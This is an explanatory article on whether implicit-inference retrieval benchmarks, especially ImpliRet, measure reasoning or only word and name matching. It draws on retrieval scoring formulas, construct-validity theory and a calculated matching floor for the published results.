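# Do benchmarks of implicit inference measure reasoning, or the matching of words and names?

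## What do these benchmarks ask, and how are they scored?

Implicit inference is working out a fact that a text does not state but that follows from the text together with arithmetic, a calendar or general knowledge. For example, someone who reads that a friend spent the morning at Big Ben can infer that the friend was in the United Kingdom. To test and compare AI systems on this skill, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

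Many of these benchmarks test retrieval, in which a system such as a search engine takes a question (the query) and ranks documents by how relevant each one seems. A document may be a web page, an email or a single chat message. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) point out in *IMPLIRET* that in popular retrieval benchmarks such as BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields, the queries share words with the documents that answer them. A system can do well on BEIR by comparing words. Benchmarks of implicit inference are designed to prevent this. Whether they succeed is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

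### Three items

The following items come from ImpliRet, the benchmark that Taghavi and colleagues built.

One example pairs the question "Who was in the UK?" with the sentence "Lenna was at Big Ben". Getting the answer, Lenna, requires an unstated fact about the world, that Big Ben is in the UK, and a rule too obvious to write down, that a person at a place is in the country that contains it.

In another, a message dated 13 October 2024 puts Maeve's visit to the Smithsonian "seven days ago", while the question gives the date as 6 October 2024. To connect the two, the reader has to subtract seven days from the message's date, which is in the timestamp, not in the sentence about the visit. If the message were dated 3 October, the reader would also have to know that September has thirty days to get 26 September.

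The question in the last item is "Which bag costs $1,600?", and the text is "The Prada bag costs $2,000, the Gucci bag is 20% cheaper". The answer is the Gucci bag, because 20% off $2,000 is $1,600, a figure that does not appear in the text.

A hop is one step from one fact or entity to the next in a chain that leads to the answer. The Big Ben item has two hops. The text states the first, from Lenna to Big Ben, but the second, from Big Ben to the UK, is implicit, so the reader has to add it. A benchmark can also spread the hops over several documents. If one message gives the Prada price and another gives the discount, a system has to find both messages before it can calculate the answer.

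Software can find the right text without taking any of these steps. Lexical matching means finding a passage because it shares words with the question. The words "bag" and "costs" occur in both the price question and its text, so if only one text in the collection is about bags, a keyword search will find it without using the discount. Entity matching means finding a passage because it shares a name with the question, such as a person, place or product. Suppose the question about 6 October also names Maeve. A system can then find Maeve's messages by looking up the name, without working out the date. That is enough if Maeve wrote only one message, but if there are thirty, the system still has to tell the right one from the other twenty-nine.

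A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips the inference the item's makers meant to require. The price item, taken on its own, has one. The text mentions two bags and gives $2,000 as the price of the Prada, so the $1,600 bag must be the Gucci, and the 20% calculation is unnecessary. Landmark names can also contain shortcuts, as "British Museum" does by hinting at the country. Taghavi and colleagues removed landmarks whose names gave such clues.

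### Inference in the query and inference in the document

Benchmarks differ in where the missing inference has to be made. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether boiled seawater is safe to drink. The useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, and it need not mention drinking. But the searcher can work out what to look for before searching, using only the question and some general knowledge. Seawater is undrinkable because of its salt, so the searcher needs to find out whether boiling removes salt.

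BRIGHT, an early and much-used benchmark of this kind, takes many of its queries from whole posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. To help the search, researchers often have a language model reason about the query first, then search with the longer text. When Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) ran BRIGHT with such queries in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, GPT-4's reasoning lengthened the average biology query from 115 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 656.

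By contrast, the questions in the Big Ben, Smithsonian and Gucci items are already plain, and thinking harder about them helps less. A program could expand "the UK" into a list of British landmarks, or "6 October 2024" into "yesterday" in a message of the 7th, "two days ago" in a message of the 8th, and so on. But there is no sensible limit to the ways of expressing $1,600, such as 20% below $2,000, twice $800 or half of $3,200. It is more efficient to do the inference on the document. A program can work out once that the Gucci bag costs $1,600 and store that fact with the text before any question arrives. Wei and colleagues call methods that enrich documents in advance "index-side augmentation". The index is the stored form of the collection that a search engine consults.

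Finding a passage is also a different task from answering a question about it. Anyone given the sentence about Lenna can say who was in the UK. Picking that sentence out of a thousand about other people in other places is harder, and the usual search methods do it without reading the documents, in any ordinary sense, when the question is asked. In a typical system, a retriever finds the passage and a language model answers the question, so a wrong answer may come from an error by either. To separate the two, Taghavi and colleagues also give the language model the right document directly, alone or among nine or twenty-nine similar ones.

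### Keyword search

BM25 is the standard keyword-search formula. It scores a document by the query words it contains and weights rare words more. Several variants exist. This one, from the search library Lucene, is the default that Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, adopts:

score(Q, D) = sum over the words t of Q of IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word t occurs in document D, |D| is its length in words, and L is the average document length in the collection. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain t. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain.

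*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives typical settings of 1.2 to 2.0 for the constant k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops raising the score. With k₁ = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 0.40 of its IDF, two contribute 0.57, three contribute 0.67, and the total never reaches the full IDF. The constant b lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more words of every sort. With b = 0.75 and the same k₁, a single occurrence in a document of twice the average length contributes only 0.28 of the word's IDF.

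Now take the query "Who was in the UK?" and a collection of three documents, each six words long.

| Document | Words shared with the query | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lenna was at Big Ben yesterday | was | 0.19 |
| B. Omar read the news in bed | the, in | 0.58 |
| C. Priya was reading about the UK | was, the, UK | 0.77 |

"Was" and "the" each occur in two of the three documents, so their IDF is ln(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.47. "In" and "UK" each occur in one document, so their IDF is ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98. "Who" occurs in none and adds nothing. Because the documents are equally long, the length correction has no effect, and each shared word contributes 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 of its IDF. Document A scores 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.19, document B scores 0.4 × (0.47 + 0.98) = 0.58, and document C scores 0.4 × (0.47 + 0.47 + 0.98) = 0.77.

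So document C, which shares the most words with the question, ranks first, even though Priya may have been reading in another country, such as Peru. Document B, about a man with a newspaper, ranks second. Document A, about Lenna, ranks last, although it is the only right one. Many search programs drop very common words before scoring. Without "was", "at", "in" and "the", document C still scores 0.39 for "UK", and the other two score zero. Document B then no longer ranks above document A, but the change doesn't help document A, which has no remaining words in common with the question.

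The 1 inside the logarithm matters in a collection this small. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook page, covers an older form of the IDF without the 1. That form is negative for any word found in more than half of the documents. "Was" would then have a weight of −0.51, and sharing it with the query would lower a document's score.

### Neural retrievers

Xu and colleagues use "lexical gap" to mean the difference between the words in a query and the related words in a relevant document, such as "computer" in the query and "PC" in the document. Neural retrievers learn from data to bridge this gap, and they differ mainly in how early they combine information from the query and the document.

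A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. In the system of *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), one neural network encodes the questions, another encodes the passages, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes them once and stores them, which makes search fast even over very large collections. However, one vector has to represent everything in the document, which *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes as a bottleneck for fine-grained cues such as exact wording. The single vector also matters for implicit inference, because Lenna's sentence can come up for "the UK" only if its stored vector already lies near the question's. This may well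 happen for Big Ben, since texts often mention Big Ben and the UK together. It is much less obvious why "seven days ago" in a message of 13 October should end up near 6 October.

*ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) introduced late-interaction retrieval, which keeps one vector for every token. For each query token, the system finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities to score the document. The surrounding words influence each token's vector, so "bank" beside "river" gets a different vector from "bank" beside "loan". The system still encodes the query and document separately, so it can store the document vectors in advance. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) notes that if identical tokens count as 1 and all others as 0, the formula reduces to keyword matching. On the three documents above, it would then give 1 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C, the same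 order as BM25. With learned similarities, "Big Ben" in document A can partly match "UK", but document C contains "UK" itself and will usually score higher for that token.

A reranker takes a short list of candidates from a faster method and puts it in a better order. The usual type is the cross-encoder, a neural network that receives the query and one document as a single sequence and returns a relevance score. Every word of the query can affect how the network processes every word of the document, so the comparison is much finer than one between stored vectors. However, nothing can be computed before the query arrives, and each pair requires a full run of the network. Khattab and Zaharia found that their own method, used as a reranker, ran at more than 170 times the speed of the models of the time that read the query and document together. Cross-encoders are therefore used after a faster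 first stage. In a code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), BM25 fetches 100 documents and a cross-encoder keeps the best 10. Large language models can also rerank, and according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) they do so best on hard cases where judging relevance takes reasoning beyond similarity of meaning. No reranker can recover a document that the first stage left out. If BM25 passed on only its top two in the example above, the reranker would receive Omar and Priya but not Lenna.

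### Scores

The usual score for a ranking is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each relevant document earns a credit of 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. Below rank 10 it earns nothing. The sum of the credits, divided by the sum that a perfect ranking would earn, is the score. (Where a benchmark grades relevance in degrees, a more relevant document earns proportionately more.)

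In the BM25 example, only Lenna's sentence is relevant, and it is ranked third. A perfect ranking would get a credit of 1, so nDCG@10 is 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.50. This is the lowest possible score when one document in a collection of three is relevant, so 0.50 looks high for a search that ranked the right document last. If two documents are relevant and are ranked 2 and 5, their credits are 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect ranking would put them at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1.63, so the score is 0.62.

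Papers often multiply nDCG@10 by 100 and average it over all queries. Lù compared variants and settings of BM25 on BEIR and found averages between 39.5 and 42.0, so the choice among them matters little there. Abdallah and colleagues report that dense retrievers score as high as 59.0 on BEIR and as low as 18.3 on BRIGHT.

Different rankings can produce the same average score. A system can score 15 by ranking the right document first for 15% of the questions and outside the top ten for the rest, or by ranking it tenth for about half of the questions and outside the top ten for the rest. MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank, helps to tell these cases apart. It is the mean, over all questions, of one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, with zero where the first ten results contain none. The first system has an MRR@10 of 0.15, and the second has about 0.05.

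Some benchmarks score written answers with ROUGE, a family of scores for the proportion of words two texts share. Taghavi and colleagues use ROUGE-1 recall, the proportion of words in the reference answer that also occur in the system's answer. It takes little compute and needs no human judge, but it is itself a form of word matching. If the reference answer is "Gucci bag", the wrong answer "Prada bag" and the right answer "Gucci" both score 50%, while "either the Gucci bag or the Prada bag" scores 100%.

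## What would show that a score measures reasoning?

Psychologists had this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to affect how people do on a test. Reasoning is a construct too. The paper explains how to check a test when there is no accepted measure of the construct to compare it with.

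### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl ask for a theory that predicts how test scores should relate to other observable things. They call these relations a nomological network. Suppose that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without a theory, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs one, because ambitious students might also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because they are evidence against ambition as the explanation.

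A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. If the scores on a landmark benchmark collapse after its makers reword the documents, the old scores may have come from matching shared words. But unfamiliar wording may also interfere with real inference, or the new wording may have been confusing.

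In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) combines the various kinds of validity into one judgement about what a score means. Validity then belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same landmark score could be good evidence that a system finds where people are but poor evidence that it reasons. Messick asks for evidence on six matters: the content of the test, the processes people use to answer it, how the test combines answers into a score, how far the results generalise, how they relate to other measures, and the consequences of using them. A test can be flawed because it leaves out part of the construct or because its scores depend on something outside the construct. The second flaw can make items too hard, as when a history test uses needlessly difficult prose, or too easy, as when the wording gives the answer away. Shortcuts make items too easy, which Messick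 calls "construct-irrelevant easiness".

The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that validity should not rest on correlations. If measuring meant only correlating, "everything measures everything else to a certain extent", and every test would be valid. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

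The disagreement matters for AI benchmarks because large language models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Landmark scores will therefore probably correlate with reasoning scores across models, even if the landmark items need no reasoning. That correlation would fit at least a sparse network of predictions. But the landmark score would not meet the causal definition, because improving only a model's inference would leave the score unchanged. In practice, the two sides would run many of the same checks. Cronbach and Meehl recommend experiments and observation of how people reach their answers, and Messick suggests that direct study of the process may be the most illuminating evidence.

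### Five kinds of evidence, applied to Big Ben

A test has face validity if it appears to measure what it is meant to measure. The item about Lenna at Big Ben has face validity because its text never mentions the UK. But an item about the British Museum would look just as suitable, even though the word "British" hints at the country.

Content validity means that the items cover all the important parts of what the test is supposed to measure. Landmark items cover only one kind of implicit inference, so without items about dates, prices and so on, they can't support a claim about implicit inference in general. Even a claim about landmarks alone would need items about obscure landmarks as well as famous ones.

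A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. Systems that do well on landmark items should also do well on items where, for example, someone pays for lunch in yen and the question asks who was in Japan. A test also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores follow scores on tests of different abilities less closely. If landmark items ranked systems in the same order as a quiz on which country each landmark is in, there would be little evidence that the items measure anything beyond knowledge of landmarks.

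A test has criterion validity when its scores agree with an independent outcome that the tester cares about. For example, an employer might want an assistant that reads staff messages and lists who was abroad each week. The employer could compare the assistant's landmark score with how often its lists match the travel records.

### What benchmark makers report

Few benchmarks come with all this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The papers were selected from 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

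Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Of all the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers found 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others can't tell whether a two-point lead is luck. About half (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

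These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim of validity. The second recommendation is especially useful here. If a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, Bean and colleagues would test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. For the Big Ben item, that means asking each model which country Big Ben is in. If a model gets this wrong, its wrong answer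 about Lenna is weak evidence about its inference, because it lacked the knowledge the item requires.

As an example, Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its makers attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues want to know how much each contributes. They judge GSM8K to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people take its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Treating a landmark score as a score for "implicit inference" involves the same step from a particular kind of question to a general ability.

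### Looking for a reasoning factor

According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with these networks. Ryan Othniel Kearns, the second author of the benchmark review, attempted something similar for language models in an Oxford master's thesis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many scores. In its basic form,

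x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores on the tests, f is its standing on each hidden factor, L holds the weights (called loadings) that connect factors to tests, and e is error peculiar to each test. If two tests measure the same ability, they should load on the same factor, and a test of something else should not.

Kearns changed the basic form in two ways. The new version, called the structured capabilities model, lets the size of a language model influence its standing on the factors. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing:

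expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is ability, β is the difficulty of the task, α is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. A task with six options has c = 1/6, or 0.17. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty would score 0.58, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The analysis used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was once too difficult for language models. With the basic form, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and scores on that factor rose with model size. With the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor mostly reflected size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave 41%,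 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to be the main reason the factor split. All three factors in the structured model still correlated with size.

Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Their predictions were more accurate than an existing method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

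None of the factors is clearly "reasoning". Logical deduction loads on the same factor as detecting sarcasm, while keeping track of shuffled objects loads on another. Date understanding, the task most like the Smithsonian item, shares a factor with counting objects and recommending films. Kearns described the factors after seeing which tasks loaded on them, and made no causal claim. Tests that can be solved with the same shortcut would also load together. Factor analysis can therefore cast doubt on a claim that two benchmarks measure the same ability, but it can't establish that the ability is inference.

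### Rival explanations and what they predict

A more direct check is to run an ablation, in which researchers remove or change one element of the test items and compare the scores. An ablation is useful only if the possible explanations of the score predict different results.

Suppose a system must search a collection of messages to answer "What day was Lenna's school trip to the UK?" The right message is "Lenna's school trip to Big Ben was on Tuesday", and the others are about other people, activities and places. The system could pick the right message by inferring that a trip to Big Ben is a trip to the UK. It could also match the words "school trip" or the name "Lenna", or rely on a stored association between "Big Ben" and "UK" without working out where the trip went. All four methods succeed on this item, but some may fail when the wording changes.

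| Route the system relies on | "School trip" becomes "class outing" in the message | "To Big Ben" is missing | Every other message names Lenna too | "To Big Ben" becomes "to a Big Ben exhibition in Oslo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Picks the message | Rejects it | Picks it | Rejects it |
| Matching ordinary words | Loses it | Picks it | Picks it | Picks it |
| Matching names | Picks it | Picks it | Has to guess | Picks it |
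| Stored association | Picks it | Loses it | Picks it | Picks it |

A system that uses inference should stop picking the message when "to Big Ben" is missing, because nothing then places the trip in the UK. It should also reject the Oslo version, which places the trip in Norway. Stored association gives the same results as inference until the Oslo version, which it still picks because "Big Ben" suggests the UK. An ordinary keyword search combines the two matching routes, since it treats a name like any other word.

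A fifth explanation is that the score depends on how easy the message is to find. The message may rank lower when many others in the collection resemble it. If so, rewording it or putting Lenna's name in every message would lower the score, but the system would still answer correctly if it were given the right message. Changing the landmark would make no difference, because the system could still copy "Tuesday" from the message.

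Real systems probably mix these routes, so their scores will often fall only partly. Cronbach and Meehl expected this, and wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, with upper and lower limits where possible, instead of pronouncing it valid. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. An ablation can set a similar limit. If a system gets 60% of items right, and 45% after the shared words are removed, a quarter of its original score depended on those words, provided that the rewording didn't lower the score in some other way. The remaining three quarters could still come from inference, names, associations or an easy search.

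The best items for telling reasoning from matching are those where a shortcut leads to a wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text, and asked models to write in them without seeing any examples of the output. A model that only reproduced familiar patterns would tend to break the rules. Across three families of tasks, the models moved towards what the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence that language models can follow meaning even when it conflicts with familiar patterns. It doesn't establish whether they do so on a particular benchmark because, as Zimmerman and colleagues point out, a correct answer does not reveal the process behind it.

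### Why a hard test may be a bad one

Low scores from strong systems are not enough to show that a benchmark tests reasoning. If someone shuffled the answer key, every system would do badly and the benchmark would measure nothing. If someone translated the documents into Finnish and left the questions in English, keyword search would find very little, although the questions would require no more inference than before, only translation as well.

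Ambiguous items can lower scores too. If another message puts Omar in Edinburgh, "Who was in the UK?" has two correct answers, and a system that answers "Omar" may be marked wrong. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect system will score about 90%. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test on which students often misread the questions. Once the tester notices this, they can no longer conclude from a low score that a student is bad at mathematics.

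On a retrieval benchmark, a low score may also come from the search. Suppose a retriever finds the right message for 30% of questions, and a language model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the message and none when it doesn't. The final score is 28.5%, even though the language model makes few inference mistakes. The score is the same if the retriever finds the message for 95% of questions and the language model answers 30% of those correctly, but then nearly all the failures happen after the search. Giving the language model the right message for every question distinguishes the two cases. Bean and colleagues also recommend checking whether errors are associated with something other than the target ability, such as long documents or an awkward answer format.

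### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

Many users of a search system will care only that it finds what they want. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar attitude in an employer who uses a block test because it predicts something useful, and does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks. They also quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who dismissed claims that a test measures anything beyond its criterion as "pure speculation". Messick accepts a version of this view, saying that a test used only to predict performance in a job that requires reading can require reading too without harm. Similarly, a company whose messages always contain full names, and whose staff always search by name, has little reason to object to name matching.

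Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor usually has to predict how someone will behave in situations where nobody has measured the test's predictive power. The prediction then depends on what the test measures. Someone choosing a search system by its benchmark score is in a similar position, because the system will have to search new material. A system that scored well by matching names will probably do well on other messages with names in them and badly where people write "my sister" or "the boss". That change should have less effect on a system that scored well by inference. GSM8K already gives reason for caution, since Bean and colleagues note that performance drops significantly on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

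Buyers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the system on a sample of their own messages. If future messages resemble the sample, the results are better evidence for their purposes than any argument about what a benchmark measures. The makers of a public benchmark can't run that test for every user, so they need to know whether a score came from reasoning or from matching words and names before they can say where else it will hold.

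## What do keyword search and neural retrievers score on the same implicit facts?

On ImpliRet, the benchmark with the Big Ben and Gucci items, keyword search does only slightly worse than newer methods, and every system does badly. Taghavi and colleagues ran BM25, a keyword search method, and five other systems over the same documents. BM25 averaged an nDCG@10 of 12.24 out of 100, and the best system, a dense retriever called Dragon+, averaged 14.91.

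Perhaps none of these systems can infer an unstated fact. But a system would also score about 15 if it used a name or a topic to find the right group of documents and then picked at random within the group. This follows from how the items were made.

### How the items are made

Each item starts from a pair, such as Big Ben and the UK. The first half goes into a document and the second half into a query. A set has 30 pairs, such as 30 landmarks in 30 countries. Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, writes one document for each pair, and each document is the only right answer to one query. Three kinds of inference (landmarks, prices and dates) and two styles of text make six conditions. Each condition has 50 sets, which gives 1,500 documents and 1,500 queries per condition and 9,000 queries in all. For each query, a retriever searches only the 1,500 documents in that query's condition.

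In the chat style, each document is a ten-turn conversation between two people. The main speaker is the same in all thirty chats of a set and never appears in another set, while the other speaker changes with each chat. Chats average about 500 tokens, and only one turn contains the relevant fact. In the forum style, each set is a discussion thread on its own topic, where thirty users each write a five-sentence reply to the same opening question. The replies average about 150 tokens.

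For the price items, an algorithm spaces thirty target prices evenly from $50 to $2,050 for forum posts and from $50 to $3,050 for chats. It then looks for a base price and a simple multiplier that give each target. No price occurs twice in a set.

For dates in forum posts, the algorithm picks days in 2024 that are two to seven days apart, and each user reports having done something a certain number of days ago. Dates in chats take more work. The main speaker has thirty activities over 28 days, some repeated on several days, and the query gives both a day and an hour. A task in a chat might run "from 1 p.m. until three hours after that", so a reader has to work out the hours as well as the days to find what the speaker was doing at 3 p.m.

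The landmarks went through the most filtering. Taghavi and colleagues took museums, universities, churches, venues and other landmarks from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept those linked to exactly one country there. They dropped any landmark whose name shared a word with its street, city or region. They then used Contriever, a dense retriever, to turn each landmark and its country into vectors, and kept the pair only if the vectors' cosine similarity was below 0.25 (1 means the vectors point the same way). Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, removed generic names such as "Downtown Club" and names that gave away the country. Finally, GPT-4o searched the web for each remaining landmark, and Taghavi and colleagues kept the 100 for which it returned exactly one location.

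With 100 landmarks for 1,500 documents, each landmark appears in about fifteen sets. A query that asked only "Who was in the UK?" would have about fifteen true answers, but the benchmark counts just one. So the query also has to indicate which set it is about. Taghavi and colleagues describe the chat-style queries as asking about a known entity, and the main speaker's name is unique to the set. Their example of a forum-style query, "Who was visiting a museum on October 06, 2024?", gives the topic of the thread. They print it beside two posts about museum visits. Their retriever gave 0.39 to the correct post, by Maeve, and 0.42 to the other, by Amarantha, who had been to the Rijksmuseum in September.

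### The scores

Besides BM25, Contriever and Dragon+, Taghavi and colleagues tested ColBERT v2, a late-interaction retriever; ReasonIR, a dense retriever trained for reasoning; and HippoRAG 2, which adds a graph of extracted facts to the index. Their nDCG@10 scores follow.

| System | Landmarks, chat | Landmarks, forum | Prices, chat | Prices, forum | Dates, chat | Dates, forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
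| BM25 | 14.18 | 15.20 | 14.05 | 8.07 | 10.20 | 11.76 | 12.24 |
| ColBERT v2 | 14.54 | 17.03 | 14.62 | 15.30 | 10.86 | 13.12 | 14.25 |
| Contriever | 14.77 | 18.23 | 12.87 | 14.52 | 12.22 | 13.25 | 14.31 |
| Dragon+ | 14.85 | 20.07 | 14.11 | 15.12 | 11.16 | 14.16 | 14.91 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 14.94 | 18.30 | 12.97 | 15.29 | 12.24 | 13.42 | 14.53 |
| ReasonIR | 10.54 | 27.21 | 5.68 | 15.89 | 4.17 | 18.33 | 13.64 |

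The averages are close together, but the gaps between systems vary by column. On landmarks in chats, five of the six systems are within 0.8 points of one another. On landmarks in forum posts, ReasonIR scores 12 points higher than BM25.

### What matching alone would score

The matching floor is the expected score of a system that matches words or names and guesses the rest. Taghavi and colleagues do not report one, so the figures below are calculated from their design.

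Suppose a retriever uses the speaker's name or the thread's topic to rank thirty documents, including the right one, above the other 1,470, but cannot tell the thirty apart. The right document is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 30, so the expected score is the total credit for ranks 1 to 10 divided by thirty.

expected nDCG@10 = (1/30) × (1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3 + … + 1/log₂ 11) = 4.544 / 30 = 0.151

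expected MRR@10 = (1/30) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) = 2.929 / 30 = 0.098

A retriever that found the right set of documents but ranked them at random would score 15.1 for nDCG@10 and 9.8 for MRR@10 on the table's scale. Ranking all 1,500 documents at random would give an nDCG@10 of only 0.3, so finding the right set adds nearly 15 points without any inference.

A retriever that responds only to the name "Alex" will probably rank Alex's thirty chats in much the same order for every query about Alex. Each chat is the right answer to one of the thirty queries, so over the whole set the right answer occupies each rank once, and the average is 15.1, the same as for a random order. With a random order, the average over 1,500 queries has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so scores between roughly 14 and 16.4 are hard to distinguish from the floor.

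On landmarks in chats, Dragon+ scores 14.85 on nDCG@10 and 9.94 on MRR@10, against floors of 15.1 and 9.8. BM25 scores 14.18 and 9.23. These scores are what one would expect if both systems found Alex's chats but did not distinguish the ones that mentioned a place in the UK from the rest.

This isn't proof, however, because a retriever that does some inference could get the same scores. Suppose it misses Alex's chats for half of the queries. For the other half, it finds them and infers enough about the landmarks to narrow the thirty down to fifteen, which it ranks first in random order. Its expected nDCG@10 is half of 4.544/15, or 15.1, and its expected MRR@10 is half of 2.929/15, or 9.8, the same as for a system with no inference. Counting how many of the top thirty results come from the right set would tell the two retrievers apart. The calculation also assumes that every query contains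 a usable name or topic. Because the landmarks repeat, a query needs one to have a unique answer, but only a check of the released queries would establish that all 9,000 contain one.

### Scores above and below the floor

No system scores above the floor in any of the three chat conditions. On forum posts about landmarks, BM25 is at the floor with 15.20, as expected if the filters removed all shared words, while the other five systems score between 17.03 and 27.21. All six have the same posts and topics, so something besides shared words is helping the other five. It may be inference, but a stored association between a landmark and its country would be enough to explain their higher scores. ReasonIR also scores above the floor on dates in forum posts, with 18.33.

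ReasonIR's results are the most uneven. It averages 20.48 on forum posts, the best of any system, and 6.80 on chats, the worst. Its overall score is 13.64, so someone who compared only overall scores would miss this difference and conclude that training a retriever for reasoning made it worse than Contriever.

The low chat scores are unlikely to be a failure of inference, because a retriever could score 15.1 just by finding the speaker's thirty chats. ReasonIR scores 4.17 on dates, so it must usually leave the right chat out of the top ten, and probably many of the speaker's other chats too. Taghavi and colleagues suggest that the style of a text affects how hard it is to search. A chat is about three times as long as a post and mostly small talk, so the name and the relevant turn may have little influence on its single vector. That explanation is untested, and Contriever and Dragon+ also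 use one vector per document but do not have the same problem.

BM25's 8.07 on prices in forum posts is also below the floor. Prices are unique only within a set, so a search for $1,600 can find posts in other threads that list $1,600 as the price of another product, while the right post contains only $2,000 and a discount. The forum range contains about 200 multiples of ten, and the other 49 threads state 1,470 base prices, so about seven posts elsewhere will mention any given price. In chats, the speaker's name recurs from turn to turn and may outweigh these false matches, which would explain why BM25 scores 14.05 there.

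### Dates that lead to the wrong message

The date items contain a more systematic trap. To make a forum thread, the algorithm lists the days of the users' activities in order, then dates each user's post to the day of the next user's activity. Here is an invented three-post thread that follows this rule.

| Post | Date of the post | Text | Actual day of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 October | "I went five days ago" | 1 October |
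| B | 13 October | "I went seven days ago" | 6 October |
| C | 16 October | "I went three days ago" | 13 October |

The answer to "Who was visiting a museum on 6 October?" is the author of post B, but the post dated 6 October is A. For 13 October, the right post is C, but post B has that date. In a thread of thirty posts, every query except the one about the earliest day has a decoy, a wrong post dated the day in the question.

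The chats have decoys too. The algorithm gives each chat a timestamp picked at random from the times that the set's other queries ask about. It picks some of these times more than once and others not at all, so about 64% of the queries have at least one wrong chat with a matching timestamp.

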